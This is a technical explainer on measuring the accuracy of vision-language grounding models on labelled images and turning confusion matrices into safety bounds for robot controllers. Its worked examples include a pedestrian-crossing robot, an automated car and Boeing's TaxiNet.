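# Validating vision-language perception models on labelled images before a robot acts on them

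## What a grounding model does in a robot controller

A grounding model is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images together with text. It takes an image and a phrase and outputs whether, or where, the phrase applies, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Some robot controllers use a grounding model to check whether a statement such as "the traffic light is green" is true of the camera image, then choose the next action based on the result. Such statements, which the controller must treat as either true or false, are called propositions.

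Builders of such robots usually download a model that a company or university has already trained. They start out knowing little about how often it will be right about crossings, cabinets or whatever else their robot deals with. One way to measure its accuracy is to run it on a labelled set, which is a collection of images with known correct answers, gathered independently of the model. Whether the model will be as accurate on the robot's own images depends on how similar they are to the labelled ones.

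Robots use vision-language models in different ways. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's latest robot model, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and an instruction into the robot's movements. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) describes two designs that keep planning as a separate step. In one, the model produces the plan from the image. In the other, the model only fills in truth values, and a conventional planner works out what to do. Filling in truth values is called grounding, and it is easier to test because anyone with labelled images can compare each truth value with the right answer.

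### Crossing at a traffic light

Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024), in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, built a controller of this kind for crossing a road. They asked the language model GPT-4 for the steps and got three: approach the pedestrian crossing, wait for the traffic light to turn green, and cross. Their program turned the steps into a finite state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries an action and a condition made up of propositions ("at pedestrian crossing", "traffic light is green").

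When the robot runs, it repeats a loop:

1. The camera takes an image.
2. The controller sends the image to the grounding model, along with its propositions as text.
3. The model returns a confidence score for each proposition. Yang and colleagues used Grounded-SAM, an object detector whose score is zero when it finds nothing that matches.
4. Two cut-offs turn each score into a truth value. A score above the true threshold (0.45 in their demonstration) counts as true, a score below the false threshold (0.2) counts as false, and anything between counts as uncertain.
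5. The controller follows an arrow whose condition holds and carries out the action on it. If the answer is uncertain, it stays in the same state, does nothing and waits for the next image.

In one image from the demonstration, the light was red but Grounded-SAM detected a green light with a score of 0.4. Because that score fell in the uncertain band, the controller kept the robot where it was. With a single cut-off at 0.35, the same image could have sent the robot into the road. The band only catches errors with middling scores, though, so it would miss a red light detected as green with a score of 0.6.

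### Kinds of grounding model

Image-text matchers score a whole image against a whole text. The best known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One encoder turns the image into a vector *v*, another turns the text into a vector *t*, and the score is their cosine similarity, *v·t* / (‖*v*‖‖*t*‖), which is high when the vectors point the same way. Training on batches of *N* images and their *N* texts raised the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowered that of the *N*² − *N* wrong ones. CLIP therefore learned which text fits an image better than other texts do. This is not quite the same as learning whether a statement is true, and there is no obvious similarity threshold above which a described object can be taken to be present.

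Detectors draw boxes around objects. Traditional detectors recognise a fixed list of categories, while open-vocabulary detectors accept any phrase. *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) makes a fixed-list detector open-vocabulary by adding text at three stages: when the network refines its image features, when it picks the 900 features that best match the text, and when it adjusts the boxes predicted from those features. It outputs a set of boxes, each with a phrase and a score. In Grounded-SAM, Grounding DINO detects the object and Segment Anything traces its outline.

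SAM 3, a newer detector from Meta (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), uses one part of its network solely to estimate the probability that the requested object is anywhere in the image. Another part estimates, for each candidate region, the probability that the region matches, given that the object is present. The region's final score is the product of the two. SAM 3 takes short noun phrases such as "yellow school bus", so "the traffic light is green" has to be rephrased as "green traffic light".

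General vision-language models, the sort behind chatbots, answer questions in words. Azran and colleagues ask the model questions like "Is the cabinet currently open?" and read the probabilities it assigns to "true", "false" and "null" as its next word, where "null" means that the image is not enough to decide. If "null" is the most probable, they set the proposition's probability to 0.5. Otherwise they use *p*(true) / (*p*(true) + *p*(false)). *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a cruder method that needs no access to those probabilities. The robot asks the same yes/no question in five paraphrases and takes a majority vote. When the answers agree, it also asks the model whether the current viewpoint shows enough to accept them.

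Robots in 2026 use all of these, often in combination. In *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots that handle objects, SAM 3 searches every recorded image and a smaller general model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks each candidate against the query. *NavPatch* (2026) runs Grounding DINO about six times a second on a real robot, together with SAM 2.1. The simulated robot in *Vision-Language Grounded Semantic Navigation for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) also uses Grounding DINO and discards every detection scoring below 0.28, a threshold its builders chose by tuning.

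These models are also used commercially. In April, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a general model that can read gauges and sight glasses. Automation World's *Boston Dynamics and Google Bring Gemini AI to Spot Robot* describes its use in Boston Dynamics' inspection software, which works on images from the four-legged Spot. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the successor model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. This works like the crossing controller, with "a person is nearby" as the condition instead of the state of the light. Hansen and Xu also report 91.3% accuracy for finding the video frame in which a critical event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, where an error about one time in eleven may be acceptable.

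Wide use among roboticists is a poor guide to how well a model performs. *Pro-Bench* (Nwankwo, Alaran and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 configurations of open-vocabulary detectors, without extra training, on more than 13,000 images from robot cameras in tunnels, industrial sites, buildings and streets. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds the right objects with few false alarms. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by at least half.

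| Configuration | Mean average precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| SAM3-Lite | 0.696 | 683 ms |
| OWLv2, large | 0.567 | 245 ms |
| SAM 3 | 0.417 | 267 ms |
| Grounding DINO, better of two | 0.152 | 295 ms |
| YOLO-World, small | 0.140 | 7 ms |

The two Grounding DINO configurations came eleventh and fifteenth. SAM3-Lite led, but it took two thirds of a second per image on a high-end graphics card, which is slow for a robot that has to react to traffic.

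### What a proof about the controller leaves open

Yang and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the robot never crosses unless the light is green. They gave the controller, a model of its surroundings and this rule to a model checker, a program that examines every sequence of states the system could go through and either confirms the rule or returns a sequence that breaks it. The checker confirmed the rule, but only on the assumption that every answer other than "uncertain" is correct. The checker works with a symbol called "green" and never processes an image, so it cannot check whether the symbol matches the actual light.

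Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the whole loop as four equations, which make it easier to see where the gap lies:

- sensing: *o* = *g*(*s*, *e*)
- perception: *ŝ* = *h*(*o*)
- control: *u* = *π*(*ŝ*)
- dynamics: *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *u*)

At the crossing, *s* is the true state (where the robot stands, what colour the light is) and *e* is everything else that affects the image, such as the angle of the sun or a lorry in the way. The camera *g* combines them into an image *o*, from which the grounding model *h* produces an estimate *ŝ* of the state. The controller *π* then picks an action *u*, and the rule *f* determines the new state *s*′. Engineers know *π* and *f*, so they can prove properties of both. Sensing and perception are black boxes, and *e* comes from a probability distribution that nobody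 can write down. Existing proofs therefore assume something about perception, such as a bound on its error. Peper and colleagues point out that a new environment can violate this assumption even when the proof is correct.

Azran and colleagues give a household example of correct planning from a false premise. A robot has to put a book on a shelf. With a radio behind its gripper, the model wrongly classifies the robot as holding the book, so the planner sends it to the shelf without one. The robot detects the mistake there and plans again. A robot that steps into the road on a red light may not get the chance to replan, so its builders need to know beforehand how often *h* is wrong. They have to measure this on images with known answers, because no proof about *π* can supply it.

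### Three meanings of "validation"

Many machine-learning researchers use "validation" for the step in training where they compare results on a set of held-out images and keep the best settings. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the definitions in the EU's AI Act, uses the word in the same way. It defines validation data as data used to evaluate and tune a trained system, and "testing data" as data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market or into service.

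Others mean testing the finished model on held-out images from the same source. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training images, but the held-out images still share cameras, places and annotators with the training images.

The remaining meaning of validation is a test on a labelled set from a different source, which is what a robot builder with a downloaded model needs. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* recommends the term "external validation" for checking a model on a dataset independent of the one used to develop it. *From assistant to collaborator*, a review of AI in the care of kidney failure, counts a public benchmark as external if researchers apply it after training is complete. The test by Yang and colleagues fits, since they ran Grounded-SAM on Argoverse, a public collection of driving scenes. But they also used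 the results to choose their two thresholds, which is tuning under the AI Act's definition, so the categories overlap in practice.

A reader can therefore learn very little from the word “validation” alone. *Inconsistency in the use of the term “validation”* surveyed papers on deep learning and found that 58.7% used it only for the tuning step. External tests are also less common than internal ones, at least in medicine. Of the 83 learning-based studies in the kidney review, 72 used internal validation and 22 used external validation, with some using both.

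### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the labelled set has 1,000 images of a traffic light, and the proposition is "the light is green".

| | Model calls it true | Uncertain | Model calls it false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light is green | 360 | 30 | 10 | 400 |
| Light is not green | 18 | 60 | 522 | 600 |

Three measures come out of this table:

- **Precision** is the share of "true" answers that are correct: 360 / (360 + 18), or 95.2%.
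- **Recall** is the share of green lights that the model calls true: 360 / 400, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of lights that are not green but that the model calls true anyway: 18 / 600, or 3%.

Which kind of error matters most depends on the proposition. For "the light is green", the 18 false positives are dangerous, while the 40 green lights that the model missed or left uncertain only make the robot wait. For "no car is coming", missed cars are the dangerous errors, so recall for "car" matters most. If the detector finds no car, it gives a score of zero, and the controller takes the road to be clear and lets the robot cross, even if the detector has missed a car.

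A model can have good recall and still be very bad, because recall doesn't measure how often it reports objects that are absent. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested object-search systems on a robot's stored images of eight apartments, with 100 queries per apartment, 30% of them for objects that were not there. One system picked out candidate images with CLIP and had a language model decide from their captions. Its recall was 76.8%, but it also returned a result for 91.3% of the queries for absent objects. Another system searched the captions and then used SAM 3 to check the images, which gave a false-positive rate of only 7.5% and a recall of 63.8%. Without the queries for absent objects, the first system would have looked better.

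Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on how often the proposition is true. If the model in the table is used at a junction where the light is green in only 100 of 1,000 images, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it gives 90 correct "true" answers and 27 wrong ones, and its precision falls from 95.2% to 76.9%. The model recognises green lights as well as before, but fewer of the images show one. This matters for the crossing controller because the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measure for "true" answers is precision.

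### Distributions of images

A camera's image distribution is the range of images it could produce and how often it would produce each. A labelled set is a sample from one distribution, and deployment images, which the robot's camera will produce in use, are a sample from another. Accuracy measured on the labelled set carries over to deployment if the two distributions are the same, which Yang and colleagues state as an assumption. Any difference between the distributions is called distribution shift.

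Nwankwo and colleagues list illumination, viewpoint, occlusion, scene structure and object appearance among the things that vary in real robot images, and they left out web pictures and synthetic ones to preserve that variation. With a few additions, the main kinds of difference are these:

- **Light and weather.** The labelled images show dry afternoons and the robot also works at night and in rain.
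- **Viewpoint.** A camera on a car faces the signal from the lane, and a camera on a delivery robot looks up at it from the kerb.
- **The camera itself.** Another lens or sensor changes the colours, the sharpness and the size of the lamp in pixels.
- **Scene and occlusion.** At a busy junction, buses and branches hide part of the signal, and there are more other lights to confuse it with.
- **The objects.** Traffic lights differ from country to country, and the robot may meet a type that the labelled set does not contain.
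- **Frequency.** Each image looks familiar, but green lights are rarer or commoner than in the labelled set.
- **The meaning of the label.** The annotators and the controller's designers use the same phrase for different things.

Even when the test images match what the robot sees, the annotators may have interpreted a phrase differently from the way the controller uses it. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which may be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. They had three experts annotate their test images partly for this reason. At a crossing, "green traffic light" might include a green arrow for turning cars. If the annotators counted the arrow, a model that reports it is scored as correct on every such image, and the robot steps out in front of the turning cars.

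## How accurate perception must be for the controller to be safe

How accurate a grounding model must be depends on what the controller does with a wrong answer and how many answers it acts on. A model that is right 97.5% of the time may be good enough for one robot and far too inaccurate for another.

### Which errors break the rule

The crossing controller has to keep the rule "never cross unless the light is green". Most of the mistakes that the grounding model can make leave this rule intact:

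| What is true | What the model reports | What the robot does | Is the rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light is red | "Green" is true | Crosses | Yes |
| Light is red | "Green" is uncertain | Waits | No |
| Light is green | "Green" is false or uncertain | Waits longer than necessary | No |
| Robot is short of the crossing | "At crossing" is true | Stops early, then crosses there on green | No |
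| Robot is at the crossing | "At crossing" is false | Keeps moving forward | Not as written |

The last row shows a weakness in the rule, which Yang and colleagues wrote as a ban on the action "cross road" while "green" is false. A robot that has reached the kerb but is still carrying out "approach pedestrian crossing" could roll into the road on red, and the model checker would find no violation because the action has a different name. To prevent this, the builders would need another rule about where the robot may be, and "at pedestrian crossing" would then have its own accuracy requirement.

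### The bound for many decisions

Yang and colleagues get from the accuracy of a single answer to a guarantee for a whole run as follows:

1. On their labelled images, 98.3% of the "true" answers and 97.5% of the "false" answers were right (a later section covers how they measured this). Every answer that isn't "uncertain" is one or the other, so its chance of being right is at least the smaller figure, *p* = 0.975.
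2. The model checker has confirmed that the rule holds whenever all these answers are right. The probability that the rule holds is therefore at least the probability that they are all right.
3. If the controller acts on *N* such answers, and each is right with probability at least *p* whatever happened before, they are all right with probability at least *p*ᴺ.

The crossing demonstration had five such answers, which gives a guarantee of 88.1%. Yang and colleagues also ran a robot arm that clears red blocks off a table and must never remove a yellow one. That demonstration needed three answers, which gives a guarantee of 92.7%.

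Solving the formula for *p* gives the accuracy needed for a chosen guarantee *g*, which is at least *g*^(1/*N*). When *g* is close to 1, each answer's permitted probability of error is about (1 − *g*)/*N*, an equal share of the total permitted risk, 1 − *g*.

| Answers acted on | Guarantee if each is right with probability 0.975 | Accuracy needed for a 99% guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.9967 |
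| 5 | 0.881 | 0.9980 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.9999 |

A robot can soon reach a hundred answers, because *N* counts propositions rather than images, and an image that the controller tests for three propositions can add three. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 crossings a day and acts on five answers at each, for a total of 100. If the model is 97.5% accurate, the guaranteed probability of a day without a violation is 8%. Raising that to 99% would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 10,000 answers. Keeping it at 99% over a whole year, or 36,500 answers, would require no more than about one error in 3.6 million.

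These guarantees are lower limits. The bound counts every wrong answer as a violation, including those that only make the robot wait. A robot with a guarantee of 8% may therefore do much better, although its builders can't use the bound to show that it will.

### If errors are not independent

The usual justification for step 3 is an assumption that errors are independent, meaning that a wrong answer on one image does not change the probability of a wrong answer on the next. Yang and colleagues multiply the probabilities without stating any such assumption. Independence is doubtful at a crossing because images taken a second apart show the same lamp from the same spot in the same sunlight, so glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next.

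A slightly weaker bound, the union bound, holds however the errors are related. The probability that at least one of *N* answers is wrong is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being wrong, which is at most *N*(1 − *p*). The rule therefore holds with probability at least 1 − *N*(1 − *p*).

For the five answers at the crossing, the union bound gives 87.5% instead of 88.1%. For a 99% guarantee over 100 answers, it again requires an accuracy of 0.9999. Assuming independence therefore makes very little difference when the guarantee is high enough to be useful. The two bounds diverge when the guarantee is poor. For example, at an accuracy of 0.975, the union bound falls to zero at 40 answers.

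The union bound covers the worst case, in which every error spoils a different run. Fewer runs fail when several errors fall in the same one. If the five answers at a crossing were always all right or all wrong, 97.5% of crossings would go well.

A model with that average could still be very dangerous at a particular crossing. Suppose one crossing in 40 has a green shop sign behind the signal, and the model always reports a green light there. If it is right at all the others, it is still right at 97.5% of crossings. But a robot with that crossing on its daily route would step into the road every time it arrived on red.

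Clustering also matters much more if the controller waits for several matching answers before it acts. Suppose a model reports 3% of red lights as green, and the controller requires two "green" answers in a row. Independent errors would bring the rate down to 0.09% for each pair of images, but it stays at 3% if glare affects both images equally.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how many frames a self-driving car's detector must miss before the car hits a stopped car ahead. The detector processes ten laser scans, or frames, a second, and a tracker remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. Using physics and simulation, they found that after the tracker drops the stopped car, about half a second without braking, or five more frames, is enough to cause a crash at the worst moment. A crash therefore takes at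 least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary test frames. Salay and colleagues raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more at that rate is about 1 in 87,000. The detector can miss the car in about one frame in twenty and still be safe because the tracker fills in for missed detections.

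At the opposite extreme, a detector with the same average miss rate would miss the same 5.2% of cars in every frame and never miss the others. About one approach in 19 would then have enough missed frames for a crash. Salay and colleagues think it reasonable to treat errors caused by rain as independent from frame to frame, but a car with an unusual surface keeps that surface throughout the approach, so they say unusual cars need a separate formula. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the figures of nine and five frames for a detector that draws boxes on two-dimensional images.

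Some simulation evidence suggests that the length of a run of errors matters more than the overall error rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports tests of a simulated car following another vehicle. Collisions became rarer as the car detected the vehicle ahead more often, but the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short.

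The union bound is the safer choice for the crossing controller, which can act on a single "green". If a controller has a tracker or a voting rule, its builders need to measure how long errors last, which they can't do with separate photographs.

### Waiting at a red light

Both bounds use one accuracy figure for every decision. That figure is an average over the labelled images, and the robot may spend most of its time in a situation where the model's accuracy differs from that average.

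A hypothetical detector reports 90% of green lights as green (its recall) and 1.56% of red lights as green (its false-positive rate). If half the labelled frames show a green light, its precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.0156), or 98.3%. This matches the figure Yang and colleagues report for "true" answers, but it does not establish that the robot would cross on red about once in 60 crossings.

If the robot arrives just after the light has turned red, it processes 20 frames before the light turns green. Any "green" answer in those frames is wrong, and the robot crosses as soon as it gets one. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong "green" answer is 1 − (1 − 0.0156)²⁰, or 27%.

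The *p*ᴺ bound happens to hold in this example. If the detector's "false" answers are at least as accurate as its "true" ones, *p* is 0.983, and the bound over 20 answers is 71%, just under the real figure of 73%. But if the light were green in 90% of the labelled frames, the same detector would have a precision of 99.8%, and the bound would rise to 96%. The guarantee would then be false, because the robot at the red light would still have only a 73% chance of staying put.

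For this robot, the figure to specify is the false-positive rate on red lights. To have a 99% chance of no false positives in 20 red frames, the rate has to be about 0.05%, or one frame in 2,000. The hypothetical detector's rate is about 30 times higher.

The risk also depends on the frame rate. At six frames a second, a 30-second red light lasts 180 frames, and the same calculation gives a 94% chance of crossing on red. The true risk would be lower because neighbouring frames at that rate are nearly identical, so their errors would cluster. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the errors cluster, which the false-positive rate doesn't measure.

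### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

The red-light calculation works because it holds the true state fixed and then traces what the controller does. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) turned this into a general method in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. The method needs the controller and a confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the model reports each class for each true class. It uses these to build a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them that depends only on the current state.

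The algorithm is short:

1. Fix the true state of the surroundings, for example "there is a pedestrian".
2. Take a state of the vehicle and a class that the model might report. Look up which state the controller would move to.
3. Add the probability of that report, from the confusion matrix, to the arrow between the two states.
4. Repeat for every state and every possible report.
5. Give the chain and the rule to a probabilistic model checker, which calculates the probability that a run keeps the rule.

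For the robot at the red light, the chain has two states, "waiting" and "crossing", and the probability of moving from waiting to crossing is 0.0156.

Badithela and colleagues' own example is a car on a road of 65 cells, with a pavement beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is standing there, the car must stop in cell 56. If not, it must drive past without stopping. It must never stop in an earlier cell. The model can report a pedestrian, another object or an empty pavement, with these probabilities:

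| Reported class | Truly a pedestrian | Truly an object | Truly empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. When the perception output is "empty", the car speeds up towards its limit. When it is "object", the car slows to one cell per step, and when it is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan for stopping in cell 56.

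Raising the car's speed limit makes it less likely to stop for the pedestrian, because a faster car covers more ground between observations and has fewer chances to correct a mistake. The limit matters much less if the car starts slowly, because it would then reach a dangerous speed only after a series of false "empty" reports. The accuracy needed therefore depends partly on how the robot moves, and slowing the robot down may be easier than finding a better model.

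One case can be checked by hand. A car that starts at a speed of 10 has to slow down at every step, since 10 + 9 + … + 1 is 55 cells, exactly the distance to cell 56. In the first nine steps, both "pedestrian" and the mistaken label "object" make it brake, with a combined probability of 12/15. In the last step, only "pedestrian", with a probability of 10/15, makes it stop, because "object" would leave it rolling at a speed of one. The car therefore stops for the pedestrian with probability (12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895, or in about one run in eleven. The paper incorrectly prints this probability as 0.895.

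Badithela and colleagues also varied precision and recall for the class "pedestrian". With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped for the pedestrian more often, but it also stopped more often when nobody was there, which breaks the rule against needless stops. No setting was best for all the rules. The safer trade-off is reversed for the crossing robot, because a false "green" sends it into the road. Its builders would accept lower recall for "green", and longer waits, in exchange for fewer false positives.

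The method itself assumes that perception errors are independent from one step to the next. At every step, the chain draws a new report from the confusion matrix, as if the car were seeing a new pedestrian. In reality, the same person stands there throughout, and the detector may miss them at every step because, for example, they are wearing a dark coat.

The safety estimate also depends on what the confusion matrix counts. A conventional matrix counts every missed pedestrian as an error, even though a car that detects four of five waiting pedestrians still stops. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) instead counts propositions such as "there is a pedestrian between these two distances" once per image, with a separate matrix for each band of distances. In tests of YOLOv3, a detector with a fixed list of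 categories, on the nuScenes driving images, this method gave less pessimistic safety estimates than a conventional matrix.

This suits the crossing controller well, because it already works with propositions. However, the evaluation left out detections of objects that the annotators had not labelled, on the grounds that unlabelled objects are irrelevant to the test. That choice does not suit the controller, because it would leave out a shop sign reported as a green traffic light, which is the error that matters most here.

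### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied this kind of analysis to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network. TaxiNet uses images from a camera on an aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line and its angle to that line. A controller uses the estimates to steer straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

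They grouped TaxiNet's estimates into five positions and three headings and compared them with the right answers on 11,108 images. It got the position right in 62.39% of images and the heading in 69.99%. The heading errors were very uneven:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
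| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

The accuracy of TaxiNet's position estimates was also uneven. They were correct for 84% of the images taken on the centre line, but for only 25% of those taken far to the left and 36% of those far to the right. In 38% of the far-left images, TaxiNet reported the centre. It is least accurate near the edge, where a wrong answer can take the aircraft off the taxiway. These errors have little effect on the average because the set has 4,084 images from the centre line and only 398 from the far left.

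Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a guard that rejects suspicious images. They extracted rules from a separate set of 5,554 images, identifying which patterns of activity inside the network accompany large errors. When an image produces one of these patterns, the system takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard resembles the uncertain band in the crossing controller, but uses the network's internal activity instead of a confidence score.

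The guard accepted 82.1% of the images. On those, accuracy rose to 65.78% for position and 76% for heading, and the chain gave lower probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of turning too far. It put the probability of aborting at around one in a million. That figure may be too low, because the chain assumes each new image has an independent 82.1% chance of passing. If fog or low sun caused one rejection, it would probably cause the next ones too.

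In a follow-up, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the 11,108 images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones, a difference hidden by the average over all the images. They made a confusion matrix for each group and calculated the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 steps. The figures below are for the worst starting point among those where the aircraft is very probably centred and straight.

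| Light | Probability of straying too far |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all images | 0.307 |

The single matrix overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. It treats the light as drawn at random at every step, which does not happen at a real airport. An operator with only the pooled figure would probably reject the system. With separate figures, the operator could consider allowing it in bright light, if a 3% risk were acceptable, and forbid it in the dark.

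Watson and colleagues found similar differences in a simulated race car that uses laser distance readings. Its worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns. They suggest the car might be acceptable on a clockwise track but need more work before it drives counterclockwise.

They also derived a more careful version of the *p*ᴺ bound. Suppose a stretch of driving ends in failure with probability at most *ε* if the vehicle starts it in a suitable state, for instance near the centre line. If completing one stretch always leaves the vehicle in a suitable state to start the next, then the probability of failure over *k* stretches is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ᵏ. This has the same form as the bound for the crossing, but the condition that connects one stretch to the next is explicit, and a program can check it. The method can also calculate which starting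 positions are safe enough for a given maximum permitted risk.

### Errors in the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix comes from a limited number of images, so its entries are uncertain. The 3% false-positive rate in the previous section, for instance, came from 600 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 4.7%. Over 20 independent red frames, the probability of crossing on red could then be between about 30% and 62%.

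Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated intervals of this kind for the taxiing aircraft, but the software could not get beyond four steps in two hours. Without intervals, the model checker handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, point out another source of error. A chain has a limited number of states, such as "the obstacle is 10 to 20 metres away", while accuracy changes continuously with distance. If most of the test images in that band were taken at 12 metres, the matrix will be too optimistic for an obstacle at 19 metres, and an unsafe system can pass the check. Cleaveland and colleagues replace each probability with an interval wide enough to account for limited data and variation within a state, and the model checker assumes the worst values. They tested this on automatic braking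 with the YOLO11 detector in a driving simulator. Their estimates were conservative, unlike those from simpler models.

Peper and colleagues also use intervals, and their guarantee has two probabilities, as in "we are 95% confident that at least 99% of runs are safe". The confidence is 95% because the test images may have been unrepresentative by chance, and the share of safe runs is 99% because some runs may be unsafe on the road even if the images were representative. A single number like 0.975⁵ merges the two probabilities and treats 0.975 as exact.

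Having few test images can greatly increase the calculated risk. Salay and colleagues calculated the risk for the stopped car separately for ordinary and crowded scenes. The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, missing the car ahead in 4.5% of frames compared with 5.2% in ordinary ones. But they had only 67 crowded frames, so the allowance for sampling error raised the miss rate to 11.0%, and the bound on the probability of 14 misses rose to about 1 in 500. Crowded scenes made up at most 4.3% of the total but contributed 89% of the calculated risk. Most of that contribution came from the shortage of test images, and a few hundred more photographs of busy streets would have reduced it more than a better detector would have.

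## Choosing the labelled images and the phrases to test

The labelled images should cover the robot's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and objects its builders want to approve it for. For the crossing robot, this might be every crossing with pedestrian signals in one city, by day and by night, in any weather except snow. No public collection is likely to match that domain, so most teams will need more than one source.

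### Where to get images

| Source | Cost | Labels | Likely distance from the robot's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web benchmarks | Usually a free download | Often wrong or incomplete | Large, because people chose what to photograph and publish |
| Public driving data | Usually a free download, plus relabelling | Better for vehicles than for signals | Moderate: real streets, seen from a car |
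| Frames from the robot itself | High, for staff time and labelling | As good as the team can afford | Small, for places and seasons the robot has visited |
| Simulator images | High for building the scenes, then very low per image | Exact | Hard to judge without real images to compare |

Web benchmarks are mostly useful for ruling out bad models with little effort. The best-known ones for testing phrases are RefCOCO and its variants RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which pair a phrase such as "far left person" with a box around the right object. RefCOCO has 142,210 phrases for 50,000 objects in 19,994 images, according to *Cost-efficient Active Learning for Referring Image Segmentation and Grounding* (2026). A model that does badly on these clear photographs is unlikely to do well at a wet junction, but a good score is only weak evidence that it will work there.

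Driving data is much closer, but its labels were made for cars. When cars have a green light, the pedestrian crossing in front of them has a red one, so a "green traffic light" label on the cars' signal is wrong for this robot. The team therefore has to relabel the images by the condition the controller checks, which is whether the signal for this crossing is green.

The existing labels also have gaps. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, describes traffic lights that annotators left out, including a red arrow. It also found the same light labelled as different classes in neighbouring frames, because annotators had labelled each image separately. Machine-made labels can be worse. *CROWD* (2026), a global collection of dashcam videos, comes with boxes from a detector. When one author checked a sample by hand, precision for traffic lights was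 1.00, but recall was only 0.31. A team that used those boxes as the right answers would test its model mostly on lights that were easy for the detector.

Frames from the robot's own camera are the best match, and the team can collect them before the robot makes any decisions, by pushing it along its routes or having someone steer it. The recording should run on a timer, because if the robot saves a frame only when its detector finds a traffic light, the test will leave out the frames in which the detector missed one. Labelling takes a lot of work. For Pro-Bench, the benchmark of robot images, Nwankwo and colleagues had seven people outline about 74,500 objects and another person check the outlines.

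A simulator can produce scenes that are rare or too dangerous to stage, such as a child running out on a red light. Its labels are exact because the program that draws the traffic light also sets its colour. But if a model fails on a simulated foggy night, the cause may be the fog or the way the simulator draws fog. Simulated images are therefore less useful for measuring accuracy than for finding conditions that need more real photographs.

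### From the operating domain to a sampling plan

A sampling plan turns the operating domain into a list of conditions, with a minimum number of images for each. For the crossing robot it could start like this:

| Condition | Values to cover |
|---|---|
| Light | Daylight, low sun behind the signal, dusk, night |
| Weather | Dry, rain, fog |
| Distance to the signal | Narrow, medium and wide road |
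| Viewpoint | Straight on, at an angle |
| Occlusion | Clear view, partly hidden |
| Signal | Red, green, switched off |
| Rare objects | Temporary signals at roadworks, damaged lamps |

Even without the rare objects, these values make 432 combinations, which is too many to fill one by one. The team can instead set a minimum number of images for each value and for a few pairs that seem dangerous, such as rain at night. Each minimum depends on the error rate the team wants to demonstrate, which the next section covers.

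The plan also needs to set a minimum number of different crossings. Three hundred photographs of one junction show only that junction's signs, trees and lamp type, so testing on them can't reveal a failure at another junction with a green shop sign behind the signal. For the same reason, the images used to set thresholds should come from different crossings than those used for the final test.

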